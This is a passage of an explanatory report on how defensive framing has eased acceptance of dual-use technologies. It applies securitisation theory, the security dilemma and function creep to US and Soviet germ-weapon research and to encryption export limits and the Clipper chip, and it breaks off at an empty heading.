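# How defensive framing has eased acceptance of dual-use technologies

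## What a defensive frame is and how the warnings can be judged

Many technologies that protect people can also harm them, and governments and companies have often won acceptance for such technologies by presenting them as defence. Google described its work this way in March 2018, when a spokesperson confirmed to Fortune (2018) that the company was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone video under Project Maven, and said that its technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only." In April, Fortune (2018) reported that more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter demanding an end to the work. By June, the news site Phys.org, in *Reports* (2018), was describing the same contract as one to "improve the targeting of drone strikes", and Google had reportedly decided not to renew it.

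A *dual-use technology* serves protection or civilian ends, but also attack, repression or other abuse. For example, software that picks out a truck in a video works the same way whether the person who receives the picture wants to protect a convoy or bomb the truck. A *defensive frame* presents such a technology as protection against an enemy or threat and leaves out its other uses. The protective use can be real. Vaccine researchers do need dangerous pathogens, and police do sometimes stop a plot by reading messages.

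Computer science has a milder version of the habit, which Scott (2026) calls "sidepromising" in *Towards Closing the Gap Between Moral Justifications for Research and Actual Impacts*. Robotics researchers often justify their work by citing search and rescue, although the same search methods may work for a machine that finds and destroys targets. A defensive frame adds an enemy to the promised benefit, so anyone who objects appears to be leaving people exposed. That added pressure makes five histories worth comparing: those of germ-weapon research, limits on encryption, mass surveillance, armed drones and commercial spyware. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is the newest candidate for the list.

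### Securitisation

The best-known theory of how talk of security changes a debate comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde's 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They kept the traditional idea that security concerns survival but, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, shifted their focus from threats themselves to how an issue comes to be treated as a threat. They called this process *securitisation* and looked for it in the economy, the environment, politics and society as well as in military affairs.

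Securitisation starts when a speaker declares that something valued faces a threat to its existence. The argument, as quoted in *Securitization theory and securitization studies* (Taureck, 2006), is that unless we deal with this problem nothing else will matter, because we will not be here or will not be free. The declaration alone is only a "securitising move", which an audience, such as a parliament, a public or the staff of a company, has to accept. If it does, the speaker gains a claim to exceptional measures, and the issue moves from ordinary politics, with its debates and rules, into emergency politics. Anyone may attempt the move, but in practice success takes power and standing, so a defence minister has a much better chance than a campaigner.

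Scholars disagree about whether a securitisation must lead to exceptional measures to count as successful, a dispute that Rita Floyd reviews. This matters for dual-use technology because a defensive frame often takes effect through ordinary channels such as a budget line, a procurement contract or an export licence. Google's contract, for example, needed no state of emergency. The defensive frame is therefore a wider idea than securitisation in the strict sense, which covers only the more dramatic cases.

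Another limit of the theory, which its users easily forget, is that showing someone has securitised a threat does not show that the threat is unreal. Taureck is firm that the theory is for studying what security does, and that the analyst's own view of the matter has no place in it. Wæver himself, quoted in E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*, calls "securityness" a quality "not of threats but of their handling". A government that declares an epidemic a danger to the nation's survival, and persuades people of it, has securitised the epidemic whether the disease turns out mild or catastrophic.

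Floyd has tried to add the missing judgement with a theory of "just securitisation", in which the moral case depends on whether the existential threat is real. Nathalie Rataj, in a thesis on that theory, objects that this test is harder to apply than it looks, because it requires knowing an opponent's capabilities and intentions, and both are highly uncertain. Her objection seems right, but the test is still needed, because learning that officials securitised terrorism tells a reader how they spoke and how their audience responded, but not what the terrorists were doing.

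### The security dilemma

Foreign governments, as well as the public at home, judge a country's defensive measures. The political scientist John Herz named the resulting problem the security dilemma in 1950. Where no higher authority protects states from one another, each arms for its own safety, and the others arm in turn because they cannot be sure of its motive. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts this with life inside a country, where a person can put bars on the windows without alarming law-abiding people. Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do that could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. Germany, which had colonies, recognized that the British fleet was a threat even if nobody in London wanted a war.

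Jervis argues that how badly states suffer from the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether observers can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. These two variables give four cases.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell attack from defence** | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but states' needs may be compatible |
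| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; states get warning of it | Doubly stable |

In the doubly dangerous case, a peaceful state buys the same weapons as an aggressor and has the same reason to strike first, so arms races are likely and a crisis can easily become a war. If the postures still look alike but defence is stronger, each new weapon protects its owner more than it endangers the neighbours, and cautious states can coexist. Jervis thinks most of history came closest to this second case, because forts usually had armies and mobile guns behind them that could support an attack.

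When states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones, peaceful states can buy equipment that threatens no one and watch for a neighbour who buys something else. This holds even where attack is stronger, although a large enough advantage may still tempt them to attack first. Where defence is stronger, aggressors reveal themselves and peaceful states have no reason to acquire offensive arms.

Jervis uses Europe before 1914 to illustrate both extremes. The available technology favoured defence, and he argues that the doubly stable world would have existed if leaders had understood this. Instead, they believed attack had a big advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive postures, so they behaved as if they lived in the most dangerous world. Governments' beliefs about a technology can therefore matter as much as its actual effects.

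Diplomats between the world wars tried, with little success, to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga thought the attempt hopeless because a weapon was one or the other "according to which end of it you are looking at". John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that some cases can be clear even if the line between the two is blurred. Jervis mostly sides with Simon and proposes that a purely defensive weapon is one that can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's land. Forts and fixed guns meet this test. Anti-aircraft missiles seem to meet it too, but they can also protect an advancing army, as Egypt's did in the 1973 attack on Israel.

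Dual-use technology belongs in the upper row of the table because it fails that test. Knowledge and software do not stay behind a frontier. A laboratory that grows a pathogen to test a vaccine then has the pathogen, and a program that can break into a terrorist's phone can also break into a journalist's. Observers can't tell from the equipment whether its purpose is defensive, so they have to judge intentions, which secrecy hides. Jervis describes a problem similar to that of biodefence. A state that worries about its missile submarines may study how to hunt submarines in order to learn what an enemy could do and to design protection. The same research brings it closer to being able to sink the enemy's submarines. The state can sincerely call the work defensive, but the other side has no way to check. Which column a dual-use technology belongs in is a separate question, and the answer can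 vary by technology.

The security dilemma does not explain every arms race. Gavin, in *Introduction*, an essay on Jervis's influence, recalls his astonishment at realising that Jervis did not think it had caused the Cold War. Rivals are sometimes hostile, and then the defensive frame describes them correctly. The model also concerns states that can respond to one another's weapons. Surveillance and limits on encryption set a government against the people it rules, who cannot respond in the same way, so the danger to them is different.

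### Function creep

*Function creep* is the gradual use of a tool or power for purposes beyond the one that justified it. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, describes it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Each step looks like a small extension, but together the steps produce a different kind of system. Koops also notes that the term is pejorative. People use it to demand a debate, so anyone who alleges creep should show the steps by which it happened.

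Usually, a legislature first grants an agency a power for a grave and narrow purpose. The agency keeps the data or the tool after the original need has passed. Lawmakers or officials then widen the permitted purposes, often citing the existing power as a precedent. Secrecy weakens oversight by preventing courts, legislators and the public from seeing how the use has changed. Data-protection law is meant to prevent this by tying the use of personal data to the purpose for which an organisation collected it. However, the AI Now Institute notes that the broad mandates of police and intelligence agencies let them override this rule in the name of national security.

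The legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi traces a well-documented Swedish example in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022). A 1973 law allowed the state, with a court order, to preventively wiretap foreigners whom it believed to belong to terrorist organisations but could not deport. The law usually affected no more than three people a year, and legislators said they could accept it only because it was so limited. After the murder of prime minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending the law to citizens and refused, saying further exceptions were "out of the question". A second inquiry reached a similar view the following year.

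The line lasted until the attacks of September 2001 and the later bombings in Madrid and London. In 2007 a new act gave the Security Service wider powers of preventive surveillance, which the government argued were not unprecedented, citing the 1973 law. A 2012 act opened communications metadata, including the past locations of phones, to law enforcement agencies that could authorise their own requests.

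Naarttijärvi distinguishes this widening from what he calls safeguard rollbacks, where the purpose of a power stays the same but its limits are removed. When Sweden began tapping fibre-optic cables for signals intelligence in 2008, public anger forced the government to bar the police and the Security Service from directing the collection. Both gained that right in 2013, on condition that they received nothing about matters under criminal investigation. The government found this condition impractical and removed it in 2019, leaving a rule against using the material in such investigations. Such technical changes attract little attention, which may be why they succeed.

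Predictions of surveillance creep can turn out wrong, so they are worth checking. In *Reassembling surveillance creep*, Bøge and Lauritsen dispute the common view that surveillance technology spreads through society by its own logic. In Sweden, identifiable people made each decision, and the original limit lasted more than thirty years. A judgment by the EU's Court of Justice also led the government to move the approval of metadata requests to prosecutors in 2019.

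### Judging a warning

In this report, a *warning* is a dated public or official statement that a technology or power will be abused or will cause a stated harm. General unease does not count, nor does a prediction that first appears after the scandal. The facts to establish are who gave the warning, when, and exactly what they said would happen; what defensive justification was offered in reply; and what followed. Each warning is then given one of four verdicts based on the outcome.

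- *Borne out*: the harm occurred, and court findings, official admissions, released documents or comparably solid evidence establish it.
- *Partly borne out*: only some of the harm occurred, or it came on a clearly smaller scale or by a different route.
- *Not borne out*: the harm did not occur, although the technology was in use for long enough, and openly enough, for it to show.
- *Untested*: the conditions for the harm never arose, or the records that would settle the matter remain secret.

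How a warning is judged can depend on its wording. If a Swede had warned in 1973 that preventive wiretapping would spread beyond foreigners awaiting deportation, the act of 2007 would have proved the warning right. Naarttijärvi's evidence could not test a warning that the police would use the same powers against political opponents, because he follows changes in the law and does not investigate individual abuses.

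Whether a warning was right is separate from whether the defensive frame *muted* it. A warning was muted if officials or companies dismissed it, outvoted it, kept it from the public or met it with safeguards that did not work, because the technology counted as defence. Officials can mute a mistaken warning, and legislators can give a sound one a full hearing but reject it because they judge the enemy to be the greater danger. Heeding a warning may also prevent the harm it predicted. Such a warning should count as untested, because otherwise successful precautions would look like false alarms.

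The word "because" is the hardest part of that definition to establish. A programme may survive criticism because of money, bureaucratic habit or a real enemy, so the presence of a defensive frame does not show that the frame made the difference. Votes are evidence that it did when the record shows a majority citing defence to oppose a particular safeguard, and they are better evidence if the same legislators accepted a similar safeguard where defence was not at stake. Internal records are stronger evidence than votes, such as a memorandum in which officials acknowledge a risk and decide not to disclose it, or a legal objection that was overridden on security grounds.

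Official replies to warnings about misuse are the easiest evidence to find. Officials who only call a programme defensive have not answered the warning. Describing an inspection or a legal limit is at least an attempt to answer it, but whether the safeguard worked still has to be checked. Cases where a defensive label failed to prevent objections also count as evidence. Google's staff, for example, protested against a contract that the company had called non-offensive.

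Even a careful tally of verdicts would be a poor measure of how often such warnings come true, since abuses attract more study than programmes in which nothing went wrong. Recent warnings are also more likely than old ones to remain untested, because internal records tend to become public only years later, through leaks, lawsuits or declassification.

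## 1969 to 2001: germ-weapon research permitted for defence

Germ-weapon research is the oldest of the five histories, and enough of its records are now open to judge most of the warnings. The United States had been making and testing biological weapons since the Second World War when President Richard Nixon renounced them on 25 November 1969. According to NTI's *United States Biological Overview*, he did so because he thought germ weapons had little military value beside nuclear ones, wanted to deflect criticism of the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam, and hoped other countries would follow. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told him the weapons were reliable and useful as a deterrent.

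Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, set out the decision in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). Officials were to stop using the term "Chemical and Biological Warfare" and call the germ programme "The Biological Research Program", though the chemical programme kept "warfare" in its title. Kissinger confined the biological programme to research and development "for defensive purposes", such as immunisation, but this did not rule out research into offensive aspects of biological agents "necessary to determine what defensive measures are required."

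The qualification was deliberate. Officials who prepared the decision had advised that even a purely defensive programme would need some offensive research. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* (Leitenberg, 2004) quotes their study, in which the two kinds of programme differed in emphasis. A defensive programme would concentrate on basic research, warning devices and medical treatment, and an offensive one on mass production and turning germs into weapons. The reasoning is hard to fault, since nobody can test a vaccine or a detector without some idea of what an enemy might use. Officials came to call such work *threat assessment*, meaning research into what an attacker could do, in order to design protection. In public, however, the Defense Department described the policy more simply, and in January 2002 it was still telling Americans that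 the government had "ceased all offensive biological research in November 1969".

Okutani (2007) gives good reason to think that most of the new programme was defensive. In her thesis, *Structuring Biodefense*, she finds that the secret programme of 1941 to 1969 had produced weapons but few medical defences. The army's unclassified medical research after 1969 improved those defences without a secret offensive programme alongside it. But Senate investigators found in 1975 that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had kept a small stock of germs and toxins in breach of Nixon's order, as Wampler (2001) recounts in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*.

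### Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention

Britain's draft treaty of July 1969, reprinted in CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), would have forbidden states to conduct, assist or permit "research aimed at production" of banned germs and equipment. An earlier British paper went further and asked that suspicious research be open to international investigation. Leitenberg notes that the American and Soviet diplomats who wrote the final text left research out. According to Hansard (1971), a British minister told Parliament in November 1971 that the new text covered "much the same ground" as the British one, although it came from a Soviet redraft. The UN General Assembly approved the Convention that December by 110 votes to none, and it entered into force in March 1975.

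The Convention does not mention research, so arguments about defensive work focus on Article I. In it, states promise "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" the items described in its two numbered paragraphs.

Article I, paragraph 1 of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins, whatever their origin, when their types and quantities have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". *Prophylactic* means preventing disease, so the phrase covers vaccines. Whether a culture of anthrax is legal therefore depends on how much of it a state holds and why. The paragraph sets no maximum quantity and lists no forbidden species. A state can say that it holds a small sample of anthrax to test a vaccine, though it will struggle to explain tonnes.

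Paragraph 2 covers weapons, other equipment and delivery devices "designed to use such agents or toxins" in war or for any other hostile purpose, with no exemption for protective work. Enemark, in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, strongly emphasises the word "designed", which he takes to describe how an object is engineered, whatever its owner intends. A rifle used to stir paint, he writes, is still designed to fire bullets. On this reading, a member state could not keep a germ bomb even in a museum.

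Rosenberg (2003), in *Defending Against Biodefence*, explains why the drafters might have wanted a stricter rule for weapons than for germs. Unlike germs, most devices for spreading them have no peaceful use. A government that had built such a device for an innocent reason might also be tempted to use it in a war. American law is looser, since a 1990 statute exempts delivery systems as well as germs if their purpose is protective. Enemark suspects this difference led some officials to believe they could lawfully build a germ bomb for study.

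The Convention provides for no inspections. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and the Soviet Union could each veto any action.

### Warnings about a test of intent

In 1970, before the treaty existed, Milton Leitenberg of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote a paper for a congress of microbiologists on whether anyone could tell offensive research from defensive research by examining it. He concluded that it was perhaps possible, but that observers' judgements depended largely on what they already knew or suspected about the country's whole programme. He called this the programme's "intent". He later acknowledged that the test was circular, because a country's intent is what the observer is trying to find out.

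A later version of the paper, Leitenberg's *Research and Development in (C)BW* (1984), contrasts the mathematician John von Neumann's belief that it was "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs" in science with the physicist Rudolf Peierls's recollection that during the Second World War it had been fairly easy to work out the direction of Germany's atomic research from published papers. Leitenberg suggests that Peierls could do this because he assumed a purpose behind the research, whereas von Neumann was speaking of science in general.

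The question became more pressing when the Reagan administration expanded biological defence. In 1984 the international lawyer Richard Falk warned that only intent separated offensive from defensive research, and that this both invited and concealed abuse. Tom Dashiell, who administered the expansion at the Defense Department, replied that a better definition "would be extremely difficult - if not impossible - to develop." Dashiell may well have been right, but he conceded Falk's premise and offered no safeguard against abuse.

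The biologist George Wald was blunter in his letter to The Scientist, *Are We Gearing up for Biological Warfare?*, which called presenting weapons programmes as defensive a frequent "ploy" to win public acceptance. He noted that military funding for the field had risen fivefold between 1981 and 1987. He added that a country planning a germ attack would first have to immunise its own people, so even a vaccine could alarm a rival. This is an especially awkward case of the security dilemma, because a vaccine cannot hurt anybody. Okutani studied the army's vaccine research in detail and found no offensive programme attached to it, contrary to what Wald implied.

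In 1989 officials gave critics a more substantial answer, describing limits that an outsider could check, at least in principle. Colonel David Huxsoll, who commanded the army's institute for germ defence, told a Senate committee that making a weapon would require work on stability, dissemination and delivery, which the Convention "clearly prohibited". The Defense Department also said that its programme was not developing "any weapons, even defensive ones", or new disease-causing organisms, and that all the work was unclassified.

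### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

By the time Falk gave his warning, the Soviet Union had been abusing the peaceful exemption for about a decade. It had signed the Convention in 1972 and by 1974 had set up Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian producer of vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat did make these, but its institutes also developed germ weapons for the military. Both kinds of work need much of the same equipment and many of the same skills, so a visitor who saw the vats and freezers would have had little reason to doubt the official description. The wider Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and turned anthrax, smallpox and plague into weapons. Soviet officials told foreigners who asked that their work was defensive.

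In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), an industrial city in the Urals. American intelligence already suspected a closed military compound in the city. Leitenberg reports that analysts had seen tall incinerator stacks, cold stores and animal pens there in satellite photographs, along with sentries and a double fence. Soviet authorities said the victims had caught the disease from infected meat, and repeated this when the United States asked about the outbreak in 1980.

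The Soviet explanation was believable because cattle do catch anthrax, and people do fall ill from handling or eating infected animals. Soviet doctors presented it to American scientists in 1988. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who opposed germ weapons and whose studies had helped to make the case against them to Kissinger in 1969, was among those who found it plausible.

Meselson also led the team that disproved the story. The KGB had seized hospital records, but two local pathologists had kept notes and tissue samples. After the Soviet Union collapsed, foreign researchers could also interview the victims' families. In the journal Science in 1994, Meselson and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that was downwind of the military compound on 2 April 1979. Animals had died farther along the same line. Contaminated meat would not have caused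 deaths in this pattern, and the researchers concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the compound. They counted at least 66 deaths, while Rosenberg puts the toll at roughly a hundred.

Defectors revealed the scale of the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet Union had run a germ-weapon programme and that military work had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk.

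American officials had been accusing Moscow of breaking the treaty since the early 1980s. ConvergenceRI's *Averting biological warfare* reports that in 1984 the Wall Street Journal also alleged that Soviet laboratories were studying military uses of genetics. Yeltsin's admission confirmed the central charge, that the Soviet Union was secretly developing germ weapons. Soviet officials had weakened that charge for more than a decade with a civilian label and a false explanation, although secrecy and the lack of inspections probably helped them more than the label did.

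Falk's warning was partly right. The exemption for peaceful work helped to conceal a huge abuse. It is much less clear that the exemption also encouraged the abuse, because the Soviet military had a germ-weapon programme before the Convention existed and might have kept it under any wording.

The Soviet leadership may also have been afraid. Wampler thinks it likely that disclosures such as that of the CIA's hidden stock helped motivate the Soviet programme, and that the room Nixon had left for studying offensive uses added to Soviet suspicions. But Biopreparat already existed when the Senate revealed the CIA's stock in 1975, so the disclosure can only have strengthened a decision Soviet leaders had already made.

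### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

After the Soviet deception came to light, American officials had good reason to study germ weapons more closely. Iraq, too, had built a germ arsenal and called it defensive, and the Soviet collapse had left thousands of weapons scientists without pay. On 4 September 2001 the New York Times published *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), which disclosed three secret projects that some agencies had pursued in response. Two were complete and one was still being planned.

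*Clear Vision* was a CIA project that began in 1997. The agency had reports that at least one country was trying to buy a small Soviet-designed germ bomb. Its spies failed to obtain one, so it had a replica built to see how well such a bomb would spread disease, and tested it with a harmless substitute for the germs. The CIA's lawyers reasoned that the work was lawful because its intent was defensive. Some White House aides doubted that the benefits justified the risks, but a review by several departments found no violation and the project went ahead. Officials argued about it again after the tests ended in 2000. One said, "A bomb is a bomb is a bomb," and another, from the State Department, held that the Convention forbade even a partial model of a germ bomb, whatever the reason for building it.

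Enemark considers Clear Vision the most likely of the three projects to have broken the treaty, since paragraph 2 bans weapons and delivery devices without any exemption for defence. This is a persuasive reading of the text. The CIA's best reply was that its device lacked a fuse and other essential parts, and so was never a weapon. An appeal to defensive intent is weaker, because only paragraph 1 allows for defensive purposes. The statements of James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the Convention, do not clearly support either side. According to Enemark, Leonard explained that the drafters never meant to permit delivery devices for defence. But Leonard told the New York Times that the secret research, as its reporters described it to him, was "foolish, but not illegal", and he objected mainly to the secrecy.

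Bacchus was a Pentagon project to learn whether terrorists could build a germ factory from goods on the open market without being noticed. Its staff built a small plant in Nevada and ran it with harmless organisms. Officials defended the project as a way of measuring a threat, and a Pentagon spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, stressed that the plant had made no weapons. Enemark accepts that paragraph 1 could cover the work, because the organisms were harmless and the quantities small, but he thinks the plant may have been equipment that paragraph 2 bans. He calls its legality "at best questionable". That seems too harsh, because paragraph 2 concerns equipment designed to *use* germs for hostile purposes, not equipment that produces them.

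*Jefferson* included a plan by the Defense Intelligence Agency to reproduce a modified form of anthrax that, according to Russian scientists, had overcome Russia's vaccine in animals. The Pentagon had recently decided to vaccinate all its soldiers against anthrax and wanted to know whether the American vaccine would protect them against the modified form. It asked Russia for a sample but never received one. Enemark writes as though the project had already produced the organism, but Clarke said on 4 September that no such work was under way. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved the plan only in mid-October, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Approves Development of Enhanced Anthrax* (2001).

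Enemark judges this project the closest to lawful, because it was meant to protect people against a threat others had already created. Paragraph 1 seems to have been written for such cases. He still has some doubt about any military project that makes a dangerous germ resistant to the vaccine against it.

The projects show function creep in the defensive exemption. In 1969 Kissinger allowed research into offensive aspects of germ warfare. In December 1975, as Enemark recounts, the White House authorised "vulnerability studies" but did not expressly permit new germs or work on weapons. In 1989 the Pentagon ruled out even defensive weapons, but in 1997 the CIA began work on a replica bomb. No one had formally withdrawn the 1989 pledge, but it did not bind the CIA because it applied only to the Defense Department's official programme. Rosenberg adds that the United States left the projects out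 of its annual declarations to other members of the Convention.

The dispute over Clear Vision also bears out Leitenberg's 1970 warning that judgements would follow prior suspicion. Experts who knew the details of the project, and who worked for the same government, disagreed about whether it was defensive in the sense the treaty required. Foreign observers would have had even less to go on. Several American officials admitted that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had run the same three projects. The State Department official's objection that the replica broke the treaty remains untested, since no court or treaty body has ever ruled on it. The objection was certainly muted, because the lawyers' finding of defensive intent overrode similar doubts while the project was running, and secrecy kept the argument from the public.

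### The rejected inspections and the quiet allies

In July 2001, a few weeks before the disclosure, the United States had rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Convention. Governments would have had to declare where they were doing certain kinds of defensive research and let inspectors visit. Administration officials told Miller and her colleagues that the need to keep the projects secret was a significant reason for the rejection. Clarke denied any connection, but in the same answer she said the protocol's main fault was that "it would make it very hard to do biodefense." She was openly citing defence as a reason to refuse a safeguard against abuse. The United States had other objections, including that cheats could evade the inspections and that inspectors might steal commercial secrets.

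European governments, which had strongly supported the protocol, said nothing in public about the projects. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) quotes a European official who said that many Europeans were worried in private. The official warned that the disclosures would "make it much easier for others to claim" that their own work was legitimate biodefence, and expected the attacks of 11 September to soften criticism of Washington. Rosenberg later wrote that American allies had privately said they would have protested openly if sympathy after the attacks had not overshadowed their anger. This may be true, but it rests on private remarks. Leonard gave a more ordinary explanation, that arguable treaty violations seldom become big issues unless some government has another reason to pursue them.

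The European official's warning has partly come true. The United States has since accused Russia of breaking the Convention, and Russia has responded by pointing to the large number of American high-security laboratories, many of which opened after the anthrax letters of autumn 2001. NTI adds that other states have used American secrecy as an excuse for their own. However, Russia's complaint was mainly about the laboratories, and a government that wanted to avoid inspection would probably have found another excuse. The Convention still has no inspectors, and Dando and Whitby (2025) thought it unlikely to be strengthened quickly.

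## The 1990s to 2026: limits on encryption justified by national security

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. It hides bank payments from thieves in the same way that it hides kidnappers' calls from the police. Officials excused dangerous germ-weapons research by calling it protective, but with encryption they cited national security to restrict or weaken a technology that protects people. Critics warned that criminals and foreign spies would exploit the weakness, so both sides could claim to be defending the public.

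### Export-grade keys

In the early 1990s American companies could sell encryption of any strength at home, but they needed a licence from the State Department to sell it abroad. US law classed encryption as a munition, along with rocket launchers. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the rule covered even free software downloadable over the internet. The rule had a real military purpose, because American codebreakers read the messages of hostile governments, and strong ciphers on the world market made their work harder.

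Officials were more willing to approve encryption that was easy to break. From 1992 they quickly approved software with keys of up to 40 bits, and they generally allowed no more than 512 bits for the separate keys that two computers use to set up a secure connection. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered 128-bit encryption to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else.

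A bit is a 0 or a 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and a computer that tries a billion keys a second can try them all in about 18 minutes. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and the same computer would need about 10^22 years, which is hundreds of billions of times the age of the universe. Computers in 1995 were far slower, but a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and two larger machines.

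The 512-bit keys belong to a different kind of encryption, so their greater length does not mean they are much stronger. An attacker can break a 512-bit key of the common RSA type without trying every key, by finding the two prime numbers whose product is a known number of about 155 digits. Few people could have attempted this in 1992, but a team of researchers did it in 1999.

### The Clipper chip

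In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls on an ordinary phone so well that nobody, including the police, could listen in. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps to protect American communications, hurriedly designed the Clipper chip to replace the device's encryption. Officials won AT&T over by agreeing to buy a significant number of the new phones, and they announced the chip in April 1993. Companies could freely export products that contained it, so they would at last have strong encryption to sell worldwide, and in return the government would keep a way to listen in.

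The Clipper chip relied on *key escrow*, in which a third party holds copies of encryption keys so that the state can read messages. Each chip had its own permanent key, the unit key. The government planned to split its copy of each unit key between two agencies so that neither could eavesdrop alone. For each call, the two chips agreed on a temporary 80-bit session key, which encrypted the conversation. They also had to exchange a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, the session key encrypted with the unit key, and a 16-bit checksum. The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared.

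Police who had authority for a wiretap would then take four steps:

1. Record the call together with its access field.
2. Open the field with the family key and read the serial number.
3. Give the serial number to the two agencies, each of which returns its share of the unit key.
4. Combine the shares, unlock the session key, and use it to decrypt the call.

All this depended on callers sending a genuine access field. To enforce this, a chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a valid field from the other end. But it did not have the other chip's unit key, so it could not check whether the session key inside the field was real. It could check only the checksum, a short number that the sending chip computed partly from the session key.

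The NSA gave Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, a sample of a related escrow device and agreed that he could publish what he found. Blaze (1994) described how to get around the checksum in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 (2^16) possible values, so a user could feed made-up fields to a chip until one passed, which would take about that many attempts. The other party's chip would accept the false field and the call would go ahead with full-strength encryption, but police who opened the field would find a useless key.

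AT&T objected that its telephone, unlike the card Blaze had tested, gave users no access to the field. NIST (1994), the government's standards institute, replied that the design had met its basic objective of giving users security while preserving lawful wiretaps. NIST was partly right, because Blaze had defeated the wiretap but not the encryption, so honest users were no less safe than before. But the scheme was created to preserve wiretaps, and the people with the most to hide had the most reason to disable them.

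### Opposite predictions

In 1992, before Clipper existed, the FBI's Advanced Telephony Unit warned that within three years no more than 40% of court-ordered wiretaps would be intelligible, and possibly none. As worded, the forecast was wrong, since wiretaps were still working in 1995. In 1994 Congress had passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires telephone companies to build their networks so that they can carry out wiretaps. But the law does not explain why the forecast failed, because companies had until 1998 to comply.

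On the other side, Blaze and six other cryptographers warned in January 1996 that 40-bit keys gave virtually no protection against an attacker who tried every possible key. Later that year a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. The committee included former intelligence and law enforcement officials, which made it hard to dismiss as naive about enemies. The committee also pointed out that escrow introduces a weakness by design, and leaves information unprotected if the procedures meant to prevent misuse of that weakness fail.

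Eleven specialists developed the point in *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998), a 1997 report revised the following year. They argued that police want keys quickly, so whoever holds the keys cannot lock them away as a bank would. A corrupt employee could leak them, or a hacker could steal them and read the messages of everyone in the system. Frankel and Yung, in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, found attacks on Clipper and several rival schemes. The eleven specialists held that "the onus is on the advocates" to show that the benefits outweighed the risks and costs (quoted in Living Internet's *Encryption Key Recovery Systems*).

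Most of the same specialists reconvened when the FBI's director, James Comey, and Britain's prime minister, David Cameron, again asked for access to encrypted data. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) found that such access had become more dangerous. Companies were adopting *forward secrecy*, in which computers delete each temporary key after use, so that a thief who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. For a government to read those messages, somebody would have to keep a key that opens them. The code needed to provide access would also introduce more mistakes, and China could demand whatever access Britain received.

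Comey had already responded to such objections. He wanted a "front door", with court orders and clear rules, and thought it wiser to design access in from the start than to add it later. That is a sensible engineering principle, but he named no mechanism that specialists could test, which was Abelson and colleagues' main complaint.

### Why Clipper failed and the export rules went

Clipper's supporters had a strong case for it as a defence against spies, terrorists and organised crime. But the scheme was voluntary, so they had to convince buyers, who were concerned about their own security, as well as colleagues in government. Buyers would have had to trust a secret NSA cipher and a growing government store of keys. Criminals had no reason to choose a phone that the government had announced it could tap. Blaze thinks the cost alone would have made the scheme fail. Software was making encryption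 almost free, while AT&T's Clipper phone sold for more than $1,000, and no other company produced a full product based on the chip.

Export controls lasted longer because they did not depend on anyone's consent. The government used them as leverage for several later escrow schemes before it gave up and relaxed the rules in 2000. Abelson and colleagues attribute the change to pressure from industry, looser controls in the European Union, adverse rulings in American appeals courts and the growth of online commerce. The defensive framing therefore delayed the critics' victory by some years. During that time it also made their warnings about short keys less effective, because officials kept the limits in place on security grounds while evidence against the limits accumulated.

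### What the short keys left behind

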